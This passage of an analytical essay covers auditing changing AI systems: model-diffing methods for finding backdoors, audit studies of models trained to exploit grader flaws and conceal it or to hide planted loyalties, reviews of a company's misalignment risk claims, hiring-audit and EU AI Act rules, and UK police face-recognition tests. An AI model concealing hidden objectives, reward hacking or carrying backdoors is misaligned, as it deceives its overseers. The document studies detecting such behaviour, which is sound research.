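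Subtraction also makes sense only if the new model started from the old one's weights, since retraining from a different random seed can change what each unit computes.

### Comparing features, weights and output scores

Other methods compare learned features, which are patterns of activation that often match a recognizable concept. A crosscoder learns a single set of features for both versions of a model and gives each feature a separate strength in each version. If a feature has zero strength in the old version, the update appears to have added it.

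However, the crosscoder's own training can produce false zeros. It penalizes strength in order to keep the features few and simple. In a simplified version, if the true strength is a and the penalty is λ, the fitted strength d is the one that minimizes:

½(a − d)² + λd

The fitted strength is d = a − λ, where a is the concept's actual strength, or zero if a is smaller than λ. With λ = 0.2, a concept with a strength of 0.15 in the old model and 1 in the new one gets fitted strengths of 0 and 0.8. An auditor would report that the update had added a concept, when it had only strengthened an existing one. Minder and colleagues cite earlier work that identified problems with crosscoders and proposed improvements.

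An auditor can also subtract the model's weights before training from its weights afterward. The *Watch the Weights* method, described in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), finds the directions in which each layer's changed weights most strongly alter the model's activations. A backdoor has to alter the activations when its trigger appears, so a monitor can track activations along these directions without knowing the trigger. In tests on models with planted backdoors, the method stopped up to 100% of requests containing the trigger and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the others. A rate just under 1% would still produce almost 10,000 false alarms per million ordinary requests. Some of the backdoors were planted using LoRA, a fine-tuning method that limits the change in each layer to a few directions, so backdoors from full retraining may be harder to isolate.

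*Diff Mining* (2026) needs only the scores that the two versions give to each possible next token. The auditor runs both versions on random web text and ranks the tokens by how much their scores have risen. If the score for "cake" rises even after sentences about weather and politics, the new training data probably concerned cakes. A provider could supply these scores without sharing the weights.

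Nobody yet knows which of these methods works best. Researchers scored *Watch the Weights* by the share of triggered requests it caught, and the Activation Difference Lens by the quality of a written description of the training. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* notes that these scores can't be compared.

### Searching for a planted trait

Researchers can test auditors by planting a trait in a model and asking them to find it without telling them what it is. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in the program that graded its answers and to conceal that it was doing so. For example, the model added chocolate to recipes because the grader supposedly scored such recipes higher. Four teams had three days to discover what was wrong. The three teams with the weights and training data succeeded,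 and the fourth, which had only black-box access, failed.

This result favours deeper access, but the experiment covered only one model, and only one team lacked that access. The training data also included documents describing the grader's flaws, so the experiment can't show how much access to the weights alone contributed.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with a small language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and the single target with 56. Each target was a copy of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret geopolitical loyalty. They planted each behaviour in four ways, teaching it through either example conversations or documents that described it, then using either a weaker or a stronger method to train the model not to confess. The investigator could always chat with the target, and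 in most tests it had one extra tool. It investigated each target 16 times per tool and made ten guesses at the end of each investigation, which succeeded if at least one guess was right.

| Extra tool | Access | Successful investigations |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Summaries of 50 automated test conversations | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Having the model continue plain text, outside the chat format | Black-box | 58.0% |
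| Having the model write the user's next message | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer for it | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

In the three most successful methods, a second language model wrote a varied set of prompts. When the investigator used the same techniques without this help, it succeeded in about 35% of cases, no better than with chat alone. The gains came mostly from models that had learned their behaviour from documents, and largely disappeared for models that had learned from conversations and received the stronger training against confession.

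White-box tools helped less. The five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confession. They made almost no difference on models taught by conversations. Some tools produced useful evidence, but the investigator used them too little, couldn't separate the evidence from noise, or failed to turn it into a correct guess. A more capable investigator might therefore do better with the same tools.

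None of the tools compared the altered models with the original Llama, so these results do not test model diffing. Diffing might well work on the models trained on documents, since Minder and colleagues succeeded with similar models. The models trained on conversations could be harder, because half of their training conversations were generic, and mixing in an equal amount of unrelated text was enough to make the Activation Difference Lens fail on false facts.

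Every model in the benchmark also had a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't measure how often an investigator would wrongly flag a normal model. Suppose that 1 update in 100 hides a harmful trait, and that an audit catches 58% of these but also flags 5% of the harmless updates. Out of 10,000 updates, the audit would correctly flag 58 and wrongly flag 495, so only about one in ten flagged updates would be harmful.

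### Assessors inside the companies

In real audits, nobody knows the right answer in advance. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. It claims, among other things, that the models probably don't have strong capabilities they could conceal, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit some kinds of harm. One limitation it lists is that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

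METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, assessed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

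This kind of reassurance may not hold after an update. If the next model is much more capable, the main reason for calling the risk low no longer applies, and the conclusion then depends on the evidence that Jurkovic and colleagues considered inadequate. They also had narrow access, working only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing.

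Anthropic has since begun to give METR's staff "employee-like access" (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the company can't veto their publications but can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

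Redactions can remove most of the evidence an outsider would need to check an assessment. METR had extensive access to private data on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It published its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and describe what was missing. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The deeper access let METR question a specific claim, but readers must take much of its reasoning on trust.

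In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that assessors can verify much at present. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, considers companies' safety claims too imprecise to confirm or refute, and notes that there is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Cotra would rather assessors investigate open questions and publish as much of their evidence as possible. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, made the related point in EconoTimes that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Repeatable tests are especially useful for models that change, because an assessor can run them again on the next version.

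### Face matchers and crime forecasts

Police use much narrower systems, and only some of these methods suit them. A modern face matcher is a neural network that processes images, and researchers have had the most success with gradient searches on this kind of system. Casper and colleagues also cite work that used the internal signals of image classifiers to study their fairness. With access to the weights, a police auditor could find the smallest change to a photograph that produces a false match, then check whether an update had made such changes smaller for one group of people. This would measure the system's resistance to unusual images, but the auditor would still need test photographs to learn how often it wrongly matches ordinary ones.

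Researchers have tried the diffing methods described here almost entirely on language models, although Minder and colleagues also examined some that accept both images and text. An auditor could subtract the activations of two versions of a face matcher if one was fine-tuned from the other. But a face matcher turns each photograph into a list of numbers to compare with other faces, and it has no vocabulary into which the auditor could translate the difference. The investigators in *AuditBench* relied on conversation, so their methods don't transfer to face matchers.

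Some crime-prediction models are simple enough for an auditor to read directly. The published version of PredPol's algorithm calculates the expected crime rate in a small area as:

rate = background rate + Σ θω × exp(−ω × days since each past crime)

The sum covers recorded crimes in that area. θ is the number of further crimes the model predicts after each recorded crime, and 1/ω is the average delay in days. If an update raised θ from 0.1 to 0.3, an auditor would see from the formula that each recorded crime now added three times as many predicted crimes, which could strengthen the feedback loop between patrols and records.

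Comparing the numbers is harder when a model's inputs overlap. Suppose the old version scores an area as 2 × burglaries and the new one as burglaries + thefts. The formulas differ, but they give the same score wherever the two counts are equal. An auditor also can't detect uneven recording of crime from even a complete list of the model's numbers, so they still need a measure that doesn't rely on police data.

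## Rules for approving a system that will keep changing

Proofs, tests and examinations of a model's internals all describe the version that someone checked. A regulator also needs a rule for when the owner must have the system checked again. Laws and technical standards offer four main kinds:

| Rule | What triggers a new check | Who decides that one is due | What can slip through |
|---|---|---|---|
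| Fixed interval | The calendar | Nobody, once the law has set the interval | Any change between two audits |
| New assessment after a major change | A "substantial modification" | Usually the provider | Changes that the provider considers minor, and changes in the outside world |
| Changes approved in advance | A change outside the approved plan | The provider, by comparing the change with the plan | Side effects and combinations that the plan does not test |
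| Continuous auditing | A schedule, a new version or an alarm | Software, using limits that the provider usually sets | Anything without a metric |

An invented case shows how they differ. A company scores job applicants with a classifier and interviews those who score above 0.70. An auditor checks the system in January. The supplier retrains the model every month, and in May the company lowers the threshold to 0.60 to get more candidates. Two groups of applicants are equally large, and the impact ratio is the lower group's selection rate divided by the higher group's:

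| Model | Threshold | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 0.70 | 30% | 27% | 0.90 |
| January | 0.60 | 50% | 43% | 0.86 |
| May | 0.70 | 30% | 26% | 0.87 |
| May | 0.60 | 50% | 35% | 0.70 |

US federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.80 as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Either change alone would leave the ratio above 0.80, but together they reduce it to 0.70.

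### A new audit every year

New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, covers software that employers use to screen candidates for jobs or promotion. Under *§ 5-301 Bias Audit*, an employer may not keep using such a tool if more than a year has passed since its last bias audit. An employer can't avoid the audit by calling a change minor, but the company in the example could use its May configuration until the following January without a new audit. A year is a long time for a rented model, since Facchini's audit of one stayed valid for at most 24 days.

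The next audit might miss the problem too. For tools that give scores, the law requires auditors to compare the share of each group that scores above the sample's median, whatever threshold the employer uses. If 54% of group A and 46% of group B scored above the median, the published ratio would be 0.85, even if the ratio between the groups' actual selection rates was 0.70. Auditors may also pool data from several employers, so an employer can publish an audit that contains little or none of its own data.

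In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit under the law that they could find up to November 2024. They found 116, in 44 reports posted by 31 organizations. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, and 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some successors appeared to use data from the same period as the previous report, so a new date did not guarantee new evidence. Without version numbers, readers also couldn't tell whether a ratio had changed because of a new model or because of different applicants.

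More than half of the audits included at least one ratio below 0.80, but the law sets no minimum and requires only that employers publish a summary. Missing data make even the published ratios uncertain. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women are selected, so that the women's selection rate divided by the men's is 0.80, and another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women, between 40 and 90 of the 150 women were selected, and the ratio could be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.20. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such bounds for the real audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.80. This fell to 28% under the milder assumption that applicants with missing data had the same mix of backgrounds as the others.

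An employer that has no audit hasn't necessarily broken the law. The law applies only if the employer relies entirely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether it applies to them, and *Null Compliance* (2024) takes its title from the resulting uncertainty.

The city has done little to resolve it. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a review by the New York State Comptroller, who called enforcement ineffective. City officials found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. Three quarters of the staff's test calls to the city's complaint line never reached the responsible department. The department has agreed to most of the recommended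 improvements. Better enforcement would produce more audits but would not detect a change in May any sooner.

### A new assessment after a substantial modification

Under the European Union's AI Act, high-risk systems, including software for hiring, credit and law enforcement, must go through a conformity assessment to check whether they meet the Act's requirements. Article 43(4) requires another assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change after the system goes on the market that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

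Lowering the hiring threshold doesn't change the system's purpose. Whether it affects compliance is a matter of judgment, because the Act sets no maximum gap between groups. The provider must also measure the new configuration to tell whether the change was substantial, so the rule works only for providers that already check every change. Comparing each month's model only with the previous one would let small changes add up unnoticed.

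For most stand-alone high-risk systems, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. No outsider reviews its decision that a change was minor unless an authority later investigates.

In the example, the customer changed the threshold. Under Article 25, a company that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. Amendments passed in July 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), require the original provider to help the new one by supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and ways the system can fail, and giving access for testing. This would help an employer that knew it had become a provider, but an employer that had only changed a setting might not realize it had become one.

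### Changes approved in advance

Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after sale do not count as substantial modifications if the provider specified them at the first assessment. The provider must describe the planned changes in detail in its technical documentation, along with the measures that will keep the system compliant. The 2026 amendments did not change Article 43(4).

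The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives more specific instructions for medical devices. In December 2022, Congress explicitly authorized the agency to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application. According to the FDA's December 2024 guidance, the plan should start with a limited list of specific changes. It should specify whether each change will happen automatically or by hand, and whether every device will get the same update or each hospital will get its own.

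The plan then sets out a protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing the result and informing users. The manufacturer must set the passing scores in advance and must not release an update that fails. The plan ends with an assessment of the benefits and risks of each change, including how the changes affect one another. An early example was software for guiding heart ultrasound scans, which the FDA authorized with such a plan in February 2020.

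The hiring case shows why the combined effect of changes matters. Suppose a plan allows monthly retraining and any threshold from 0.60 to 0.80, as long as the impact ratio stays at or above 0.80. The supplier tests the May model at the old threshold and gets 0.87. The employer tests the new threshold on the January model and gets 0.86. Both changes pass, but nobody has tested the May model at the new threshold, which is the configuration that will run. The plan should therefore require the supplier to test each new model at every permitted threshold, which takes only one set of recorded scores per model. It should also require fresh test cases for each update.

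The two systems differ most in who reviews the plan. FDA staff read a manufacturer's plan before they authorize the device. A provider that carries out its own assessment under the AI Act in effect approves its own plan, and can permit itself a wide range of changes.

### Logs, feedback loops and monitoring after sale

The AI Act adds logging duties that could expose unreported changes. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, including events that could point to a substantial modification. Providers and users must keep these logs for at least six months. That could be too short in the hiring case, where someone investigating the following January might find the May records gone.

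Article 15 concerns systems that continue to learn. Their providers must reduce the risk of feedback loops like the one between patrols and crime forecasts. The Act leaves the method to the provider. Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life. Much of this data has to come from customers. (The Act has some separate rules for police.)

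Most of the requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national assessment arrangements. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for hiring and law enforcement, must comply from 2 December 2027, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as toys and medical devices must comply from 2 August 2028.

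It is less clear when Article 72 applies. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the delay as covering Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, and Article 72 is in a different chapter. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems in Digital Omnibus on AI* lists the monitoring duty as applicable since 2 August 2026 for AI in certain regulated products. But the rules that classify those products as high-risk are postponed, so it is hard to see what a provider must do in the meantime.

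According to Cooley, a system lawfully on the market before its compliance deadline stays exempt until its design changes significantly. This gives an owner a reason to postpone a redesign or describe it as minor. Cooley also gives a deadline of 2 August 2030 for high-risk systems meant for public authorities. Under the original Act, even unchanged older systems of this kind had to comply by that date.

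### When the system stays the same

A rule triggered by changes to a system does not apply when only the system's surroundings change. Brecker and colleagues studied this problem by interviewing 14 technical specialists from industry, eight academic researchers and four assessors. They labelled passages in the transcripts by topic, grouped the labels into broader themes and matched these to the stages of an ordinary certification. They distinguished accidental changes, such as a shift in customers' habits, from deliberate updates and from learning during use.

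They identified eight problems for assessors, some with testing and others with how far to trust a result. Assessors struggle to tell wanted changes from unwanted ones, can't test for future conditions, and often can't explain what a retrained model has learned. A result may not hold for rare cases or in another region, and bias that developers removed can return with new data. One data scientist described a step-counting health application that passed its early tests but later failed for a user whose rare illness affected how they moved. The developers at first blamed the hardware.

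The final two problems concern how long a certificate should remain valid. A system's validity depends on its inputs as well as its design, and a system that learns in use may change faster than anyone can reassess it. Brecker and colleagues therefore advise assessors to set a period for each system and monitor its inputs and surroundings. They advise against giving all systems the same fixed period or treating a certificate as valid until the next substantial change, which is how European data-protection certificates work within their three-year term.

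The interviewees also found it inconsistent that frozen systems often get onto the market while systems that learn in use do not, since a frozen system can become inaccurate as the world changes. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't show that the two are equally risky, because a learning system faces the same outside changes and also alters itself. The study records what specialists expect to go wrong, so it can't show how often certified systems fail, and only four of the specialists were assessors.

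### One cycle of a continuous audit

Continuous auditing checks a system automatically while it is in use. *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026), from the European standards body ETSI, sets out a procedure for doing this. The AI Act does not require the procedure, but ETSI designed it to produce the evidence that the Act calls for.

One of ETSI's examples is an invented company that forecasts sales for an online shop. The company begins with the Act's articles on risk management and accuracy and turns them into a requirement that it detect and address significant shifts in its data. Its metric is the population stability index, which compares the inputs used in training with current ones. If qᵢ is the share of training data in category i and pᵢ is the current share, then:

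index = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) × ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Suppose half of the orders in the training data were for cheap products and half for expensive ones, but 75% of orders are now for cheap ones. The index is 0.25 × ln(1.5) − 0.25 × ln(0.5), or about 0.27, which is above the company's limit of 0.20.

The software checks the system every day and whenever the company releases a new model. For evidence, it compares each day's statistics with stored statistics on the training data, and the company keeps the results for 365 days. On 7 August the index is 0.27 and has been above the limit for three days. The software classifies the system as temporarily non-conformant. The company plans to retrain the model on recent data by 15 August, and releasing the new model will trigger another check.

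An outside auditor can receive the results through a direct data connection. ETSI also describes a "living certificate", which a certification body could renew or revoke automatically as the evidence comes in.

In the hiring case, such software could calculate the impact ratio at the threshold in use. The provider would have to list a changed threshold as a trigger for a check, because ETSI requires a check for every new model but leaves many other triggers to the provider. With only 200 applicants from each group per month, an automatic verdict would often be wrong. The measured ratio would fall below 0.80 in about 87% of months if the true ratio were 0.70, as in the new configuration, but also in about 31% of months if the true ratio were 0.87, as it is for the May model at the old threshold. The provider would therefore have to combine several months of data or use a test designed for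 repeated checks.

### Failures without a metric

Continuous auditing catches only what someone chose to measure. The stability index, for example, covers only inputs. If the same kinds of customers began buying different products, the forecasts could fail while the index stayed at zero. Lowering the hiring threshold would not change the index either.

The provider also makes most of the choices under ETSI's procedure. It defines the scope, metrics and limits, and any risk it decides to accept is excluded from the assessment. In a self-assessment, it also reviews the results. In another of ETSI's examples, a customer-support assistant might reveal personal data. Its provider accepts a leak rate of up to 0.5%, measures 0.3% and declares the system "conformant". At that rate, 100,000 replies and log entries would include 300 detected leaks, and the scanner might miss others.

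Defenders can answer that every audit has this limitation. New York's yearly audits cover sex, race and ethnicity but leave out age and disability. ETSI at least requires the provider to write down its metrics and justify its limits, so that a reviewer can see what is missing. Investigators can also use stored evidence to check for problems that nobody tested for at the time. If the hiring company kept each applicant's age and result, they could calculate an age gap months later.

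This helps only if the evidence still exists and the investigator can use it. The 2026 amendments let providers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when that is strictly necessary to detect bias. But providers may not let other parties access the data, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias or its retention period ends, whichever comes first. As worded, these rules seem to stop an outside auditor from obtaining the data, and could also prevent the provider from testing a later version of the model on the same people's cases.

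The defence is therefore stronger on how often to measure than on who should choose the metrics. ETSI expects a third-party assessor to verify or accept the provider's metrics where applicable. A regulator could also let the assessor add its own. In the hiring case, adding the impact ratio of the current model at the current threshold would have been enough.

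## Police face recognition: how settings and software versions altered test results

British police have obtained independent measurements of how their face-recognition software performs on different groups. In the two best-documented cases, these measurements did not settle whether the software in use was fair. In searches of the Police National Database with still images, the answer depended on a threshold that the police could change. For the cameras that Essex Police mount on vans, the supplier changed the software after the tests.

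### How the laboratory tests a face matcher

The National Physical Laboratory's test material dates from the summer of 2022, when two police forces wanted to evaluate NEC's NeoFace program. Mansfield's *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (2023) describes how researchers recruited 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets and photographed each of them in several settings. To make the database realistic, the researchers added about 180,000 custody photographs of other people, divided equally among Asian, Black and White men and women.

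The laboratory runs two kinds of search with still images. In the first, the database contains another photograph of the volunteer, so the share of correct answers is the true-positive identification rate. In the second, the laboratory removes that photograph, so any match is wrong.

To test live recognition, the volunteers walked past police cameras during five real deployments in London and Cardiff, about ten times each. Staff scanned their barcoded badges to log every pass. The laboratory can replay the recorded video through any supplier's software, once with the volunteers on the watchlist and once without them. It records every match that scores above a low threshold, so it doesn't have to repeat the replays to test higher thresholds.

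The laboratory calls a system "equitable" if it finds no difference between groups, a difference that is not statistically significant, or a difference too small to matter in practice. The second condition is weak because a small test can easily miss a real difference.

### NIST results for other versions

Suppliers often cite results from NIST, which evaluates the algorithms that companies submit, but these do not always match the products that customers use. The Police National Database uses version 5.5 of Cognitec's software, a 2020 release that contains an algorithm called B12. By 2025 the current version was 5.9, with an algorithm called B16. Cognitec's latest submission to NIST was a third algorithm, cognitec_007. The company's marketing manager told Biometric Update that the accuracy and bias of cognitec_007 fall somewhere between those of B12 and B16 (*UK facial recognition bias report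 reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*).

Error rates can differ greatly between software versions. Cognitec's false-match rate for its worst-served group, West African women aged 65 and over, fell from 1.9% for a 2018 entry to 0.5% for cognitec_007 in 2024. A buyer who applied the newer figure to older software could greatly underestimate its errors.

Essex Police, which uses software from Corsight, cited a July 2022 NIST result for an algorithm labelled Corsight_003. The National Physical Laboratory later tested a version called Apollo 4. *Equality impact assessment* (Ashby, Housego and Jennings, 2026), the force's review of the system's effects on different groups, does not explain how the two versions are related.

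The NIST figures give the share of individual comparisons in which the software wrongly treats two people as the same person, not the rate of false alerts in a crowd. At a threshold where this share was 0.001 for white men, it was 0.0005 for white women and 0.0011 for Black women. Ashby and colleagues say the 0.0006 difference between white and Black women was the lowest of any algorithm tested at the time. Computer Weekly found no public data on NIST's website to support an earlier version of this claim.

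A camera system compares each passer-by with every face on the watchlist, which in Essex has about 2,000. At NIST's threshold, a white woman would get an average of one false match each time she passed, and a Black woman 2.2. No police force could work with so many errors, so it has to use a much stricter threshold, and the NIST figures do not measure the gap between Black and white women at that threshold.

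### The Police National Database at five thresholds

The Police National Database holds about 19 million custody photographs, and police make around 25,000 face searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Cognitec test. The National Physical Laboratory measured the program at five thresholds. The last four columns give the share of searches for unlisted people that returned a wrong match:

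| Threshold | Listed people found | Wrong matches, everyone | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the rate for Black subjects was about 140 times the rate for White subjects, a gap of 5.5 percentage points. At 0.70, it was only 4.4 times as high, but the gap was 39 percentage points. Reporting only the ratio would make the lower threshold look fairer.

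The ratio at 0.80 is also very uncertain. The standard error of the 0.04% rate is as large as the rate itself, as expected if a single person accounted for all the errors. One more wrong match for a White subject could have halved the ratio. It is much more certain that a gap exists, because a difference this large would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 tests.

Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed every wrong match in the test, but the share of listed subjects the program found now differed by race. It found 98% of listed Asian subjects, 91% of White subjects and 87% of Black subjects.

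In a retrospective search, a wrong match mainly endangers the person in the database whose photograph comes up, because police may treat them as a suspect. The laboratory estimated who these people would be if police searched for each group in proportion to its share of arrests. In the arrest figures it used, Black women make up 1% of the six groups' total, but at a threshold of 0.70 they would make up 9% of the wrong top matches. White men make up 69% of the arrests and would make up 29% of the wrong top matches, which is still the largest share because police would search for so many of them.

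These rates do not apply directly to the real database, which is about 100 times as large as the test database. If each set of 180,000 photographs independently produced a wrong match in 2.7% of searches, 94% of searches of the full database for an unlisted person would return at least one wrong match. The true figure is probably lower, because errors tend to involve the same faces, but it could still be many times 2.7%.

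The test photographs were also in focus and mostly well posed, while police often search with images from security cameras or doorbells. A Scottish review found many custody photographs unusable for face matching, as Biometric Update reported in *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%*.

### A higher threshold, reversed within a month or so

Police chiefs learned in September 2024, long before the public did, that the program was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. In *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, Wilding and Boffey reconstructed the events from documents of the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates Britain's police forces. The council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the differences, but the share of searches that returned a possible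 match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the decision the following month.

At 25,000 searches a month, the higher threshold would cut the number that return a possible match from 14,000 to 3,500. These figures don't show how many useful leads the police lost, because a possible match can be wrong. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7% of the correct matches. The loss could be much greater with blurred images, which tend to get lower scores. To measure it, the police could repeat past searches at both thresholds, using those in which other evidence later established the person's identity.

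The Home Office published the laboratory's report in December 2025, more than a year after police chiefs had learned of the problem. The data-protection regulator, the ICO, had learned of it only the week before, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

The Home Office and the council would not tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use. According to the Home Office's summary, the program found the right person in over 99% of searches at the police's operational setting. By the laboratory's figures, that implies a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, the range in which the gaps in wrong matches were large. The summary describes the problem as arising "in a limited set of circumstances".

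The Home Office's main defence is that people check every result. A trained operator compares the photographs, then an investigating officer reviews any match and looks for other evidence. The software makes no decisions, and officers must treat a match as intelligence, not proof. After the test, the police reissued their training and guidance.

These checks should catch many errors, but the laboratory did not test them. The council's documents recorded no reports of wrongful arrests from these searches as of November 2025. This is somewhat reassuring, but it leaves out people whom police questioned and released.

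### The replacement program

The Home Office has chosen a program by Idemia to replace Cognitec's. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), the program found the right person in all 3,513 searches for listed people and returned nobody in any search for an unlisted person at thresholds between 3,052 and 3,981.

Results differed between demographic groups outside that range. At a threshold of 7,727, the program found 97.4% of Asian subjects, 95.2% of White subjects and 92.5% of Black subjects. At a threshold of 2,010, it returned wrong matches in 8.2% of searches for people aged 21 to 29, compared with 2.8% for those aged 42 and over.

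The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) describes the program as "proven to be highly accurate and without bias". The test supports this only for certain thresholds, good photographs and a database of 180,000 images. The earlier test of Cognitec's program used 3,914 searches for people who were not in the database. Even if a similar number of searches were all independent and produced no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.08%. In a database 100 times as large, that could become 8%.

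The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test is more careful, limiting the finding to the version selected for deployment and to particular settings. It also promises to monitor the system in use. But it leaves later changes in settings to the police as "a matter of operational policy", so they could again lower the threshold if it produces too few leads.

In December 2025, the Home Office planned to begin operational testing early in 2026. In November 2026, it announced that police forces could start introducing the program "from next year". That same month, the police inspectorate found that the program then in use was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026).

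### A threshold taken from another supplier's software

Essex Police began using live face recognition in August 2024. An early impact assessment stated that the force would set the threshold "at 0.6 or above" to avoid unequal rates of false alerts. The campaign group Big Brother Watch pointed out that this number came from the laboratory's test of NEC's program, as Biometric Update reported in *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. Mansfield had recommended 0.6 because significant differences between groups began to appear just below it.

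A threshold can only be interpreted in relation to the program that calculates the scores, because programs use different scales. Cognitec's program returned wrong matches in a third of searches at a threshold of 0.70, while Idemia's thresholds run into the thousands. Corsight's scale goes up to 100, and Essex Police used a threshold of 55.

They had little evidence for a threshold of 55 when they began. In July 2024, they tried the system on a group of police officers and found no false alerts at 45, but they chose 55 to be more cautious. Later testing supported that choice. When the National Physical Laboratory tested Apollo 4 with 180,000 faces on the watchlist, there were 48 false alerts at 45, 21 at 50 and seven at 55.

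The differences between groups were statistically significant at thresholds of 50 and below. Black women had the highest rate of false alerts. At a threshold of 50, the laboratory estimated their rate at 1 in 375 with a watchlist of 18,000 faces and 1 in 3,750 with a watchlist of 1,800. The College of Policing, which sets professional guidance, advises that the false alert rate should usually be below 1 in 1,000. The laboratory therefore judged the software equitable at this threshold with the smaller watchlist but inequitable with the larger one.

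### Why one test found 89% and another 50.7%

The laboratory found that Apollo 4, at a threshold of 55, identified 89% of people on the watchlist, with no significant difference by ethnicity or sex. University of Cambridge researchers had tested the Essex system in February 2025 by having 188 actors walk past police vans in Chelmsford. At the same threshold, the Essex system identified 50.7% of those on the watchlist. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that it was significantly more likely to identify Black participants than others.

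The overall rates could differ so much because the laboratory's conditions made recognition easier. Its volunteers had watchlist photographs taken to the police standard on the same day as their walks, while real watchlist photographs may be years old. The days were sunny, and the researchers told volunteers to walk through the area the cameras covered and not to look down at their phones. Even under these conditions, the rate ranged from 84% on one day in Oxford Street to 93% at Piccadilly Circus. The Cambridge team tested the cameras as Essex Police had set them up, so its figure is probably a better guide to how often that set-up recognized people.

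The findings on ethnicity are also compatible. In the laboratory's test, the system found 90.8% of Black volunteers and 87.6% of White volunteers, a difference of 3.2 percentage points. The standard errors give a 95% confidence interval of about −1 to +7.4 points for this difference, so the test did not show that the rates were equal.

According to the police, the Cambridge difference was about 10 points, but the same underlying difference in scores would produce a smaller gap in easier conditions. Suppose that scores follow a bell curve and that Black participants' scores are a quarter of a standard deviation higher. If the software finds about half of all participants, it will find 55% of Black participants and 45% of White ones. If conditions improve until it finds about 89%, the figures will be 91.2% and 86.5%. A comparison as precise as the laboratory's would fail to detect this 4.7-point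 gap about 40% of the time.

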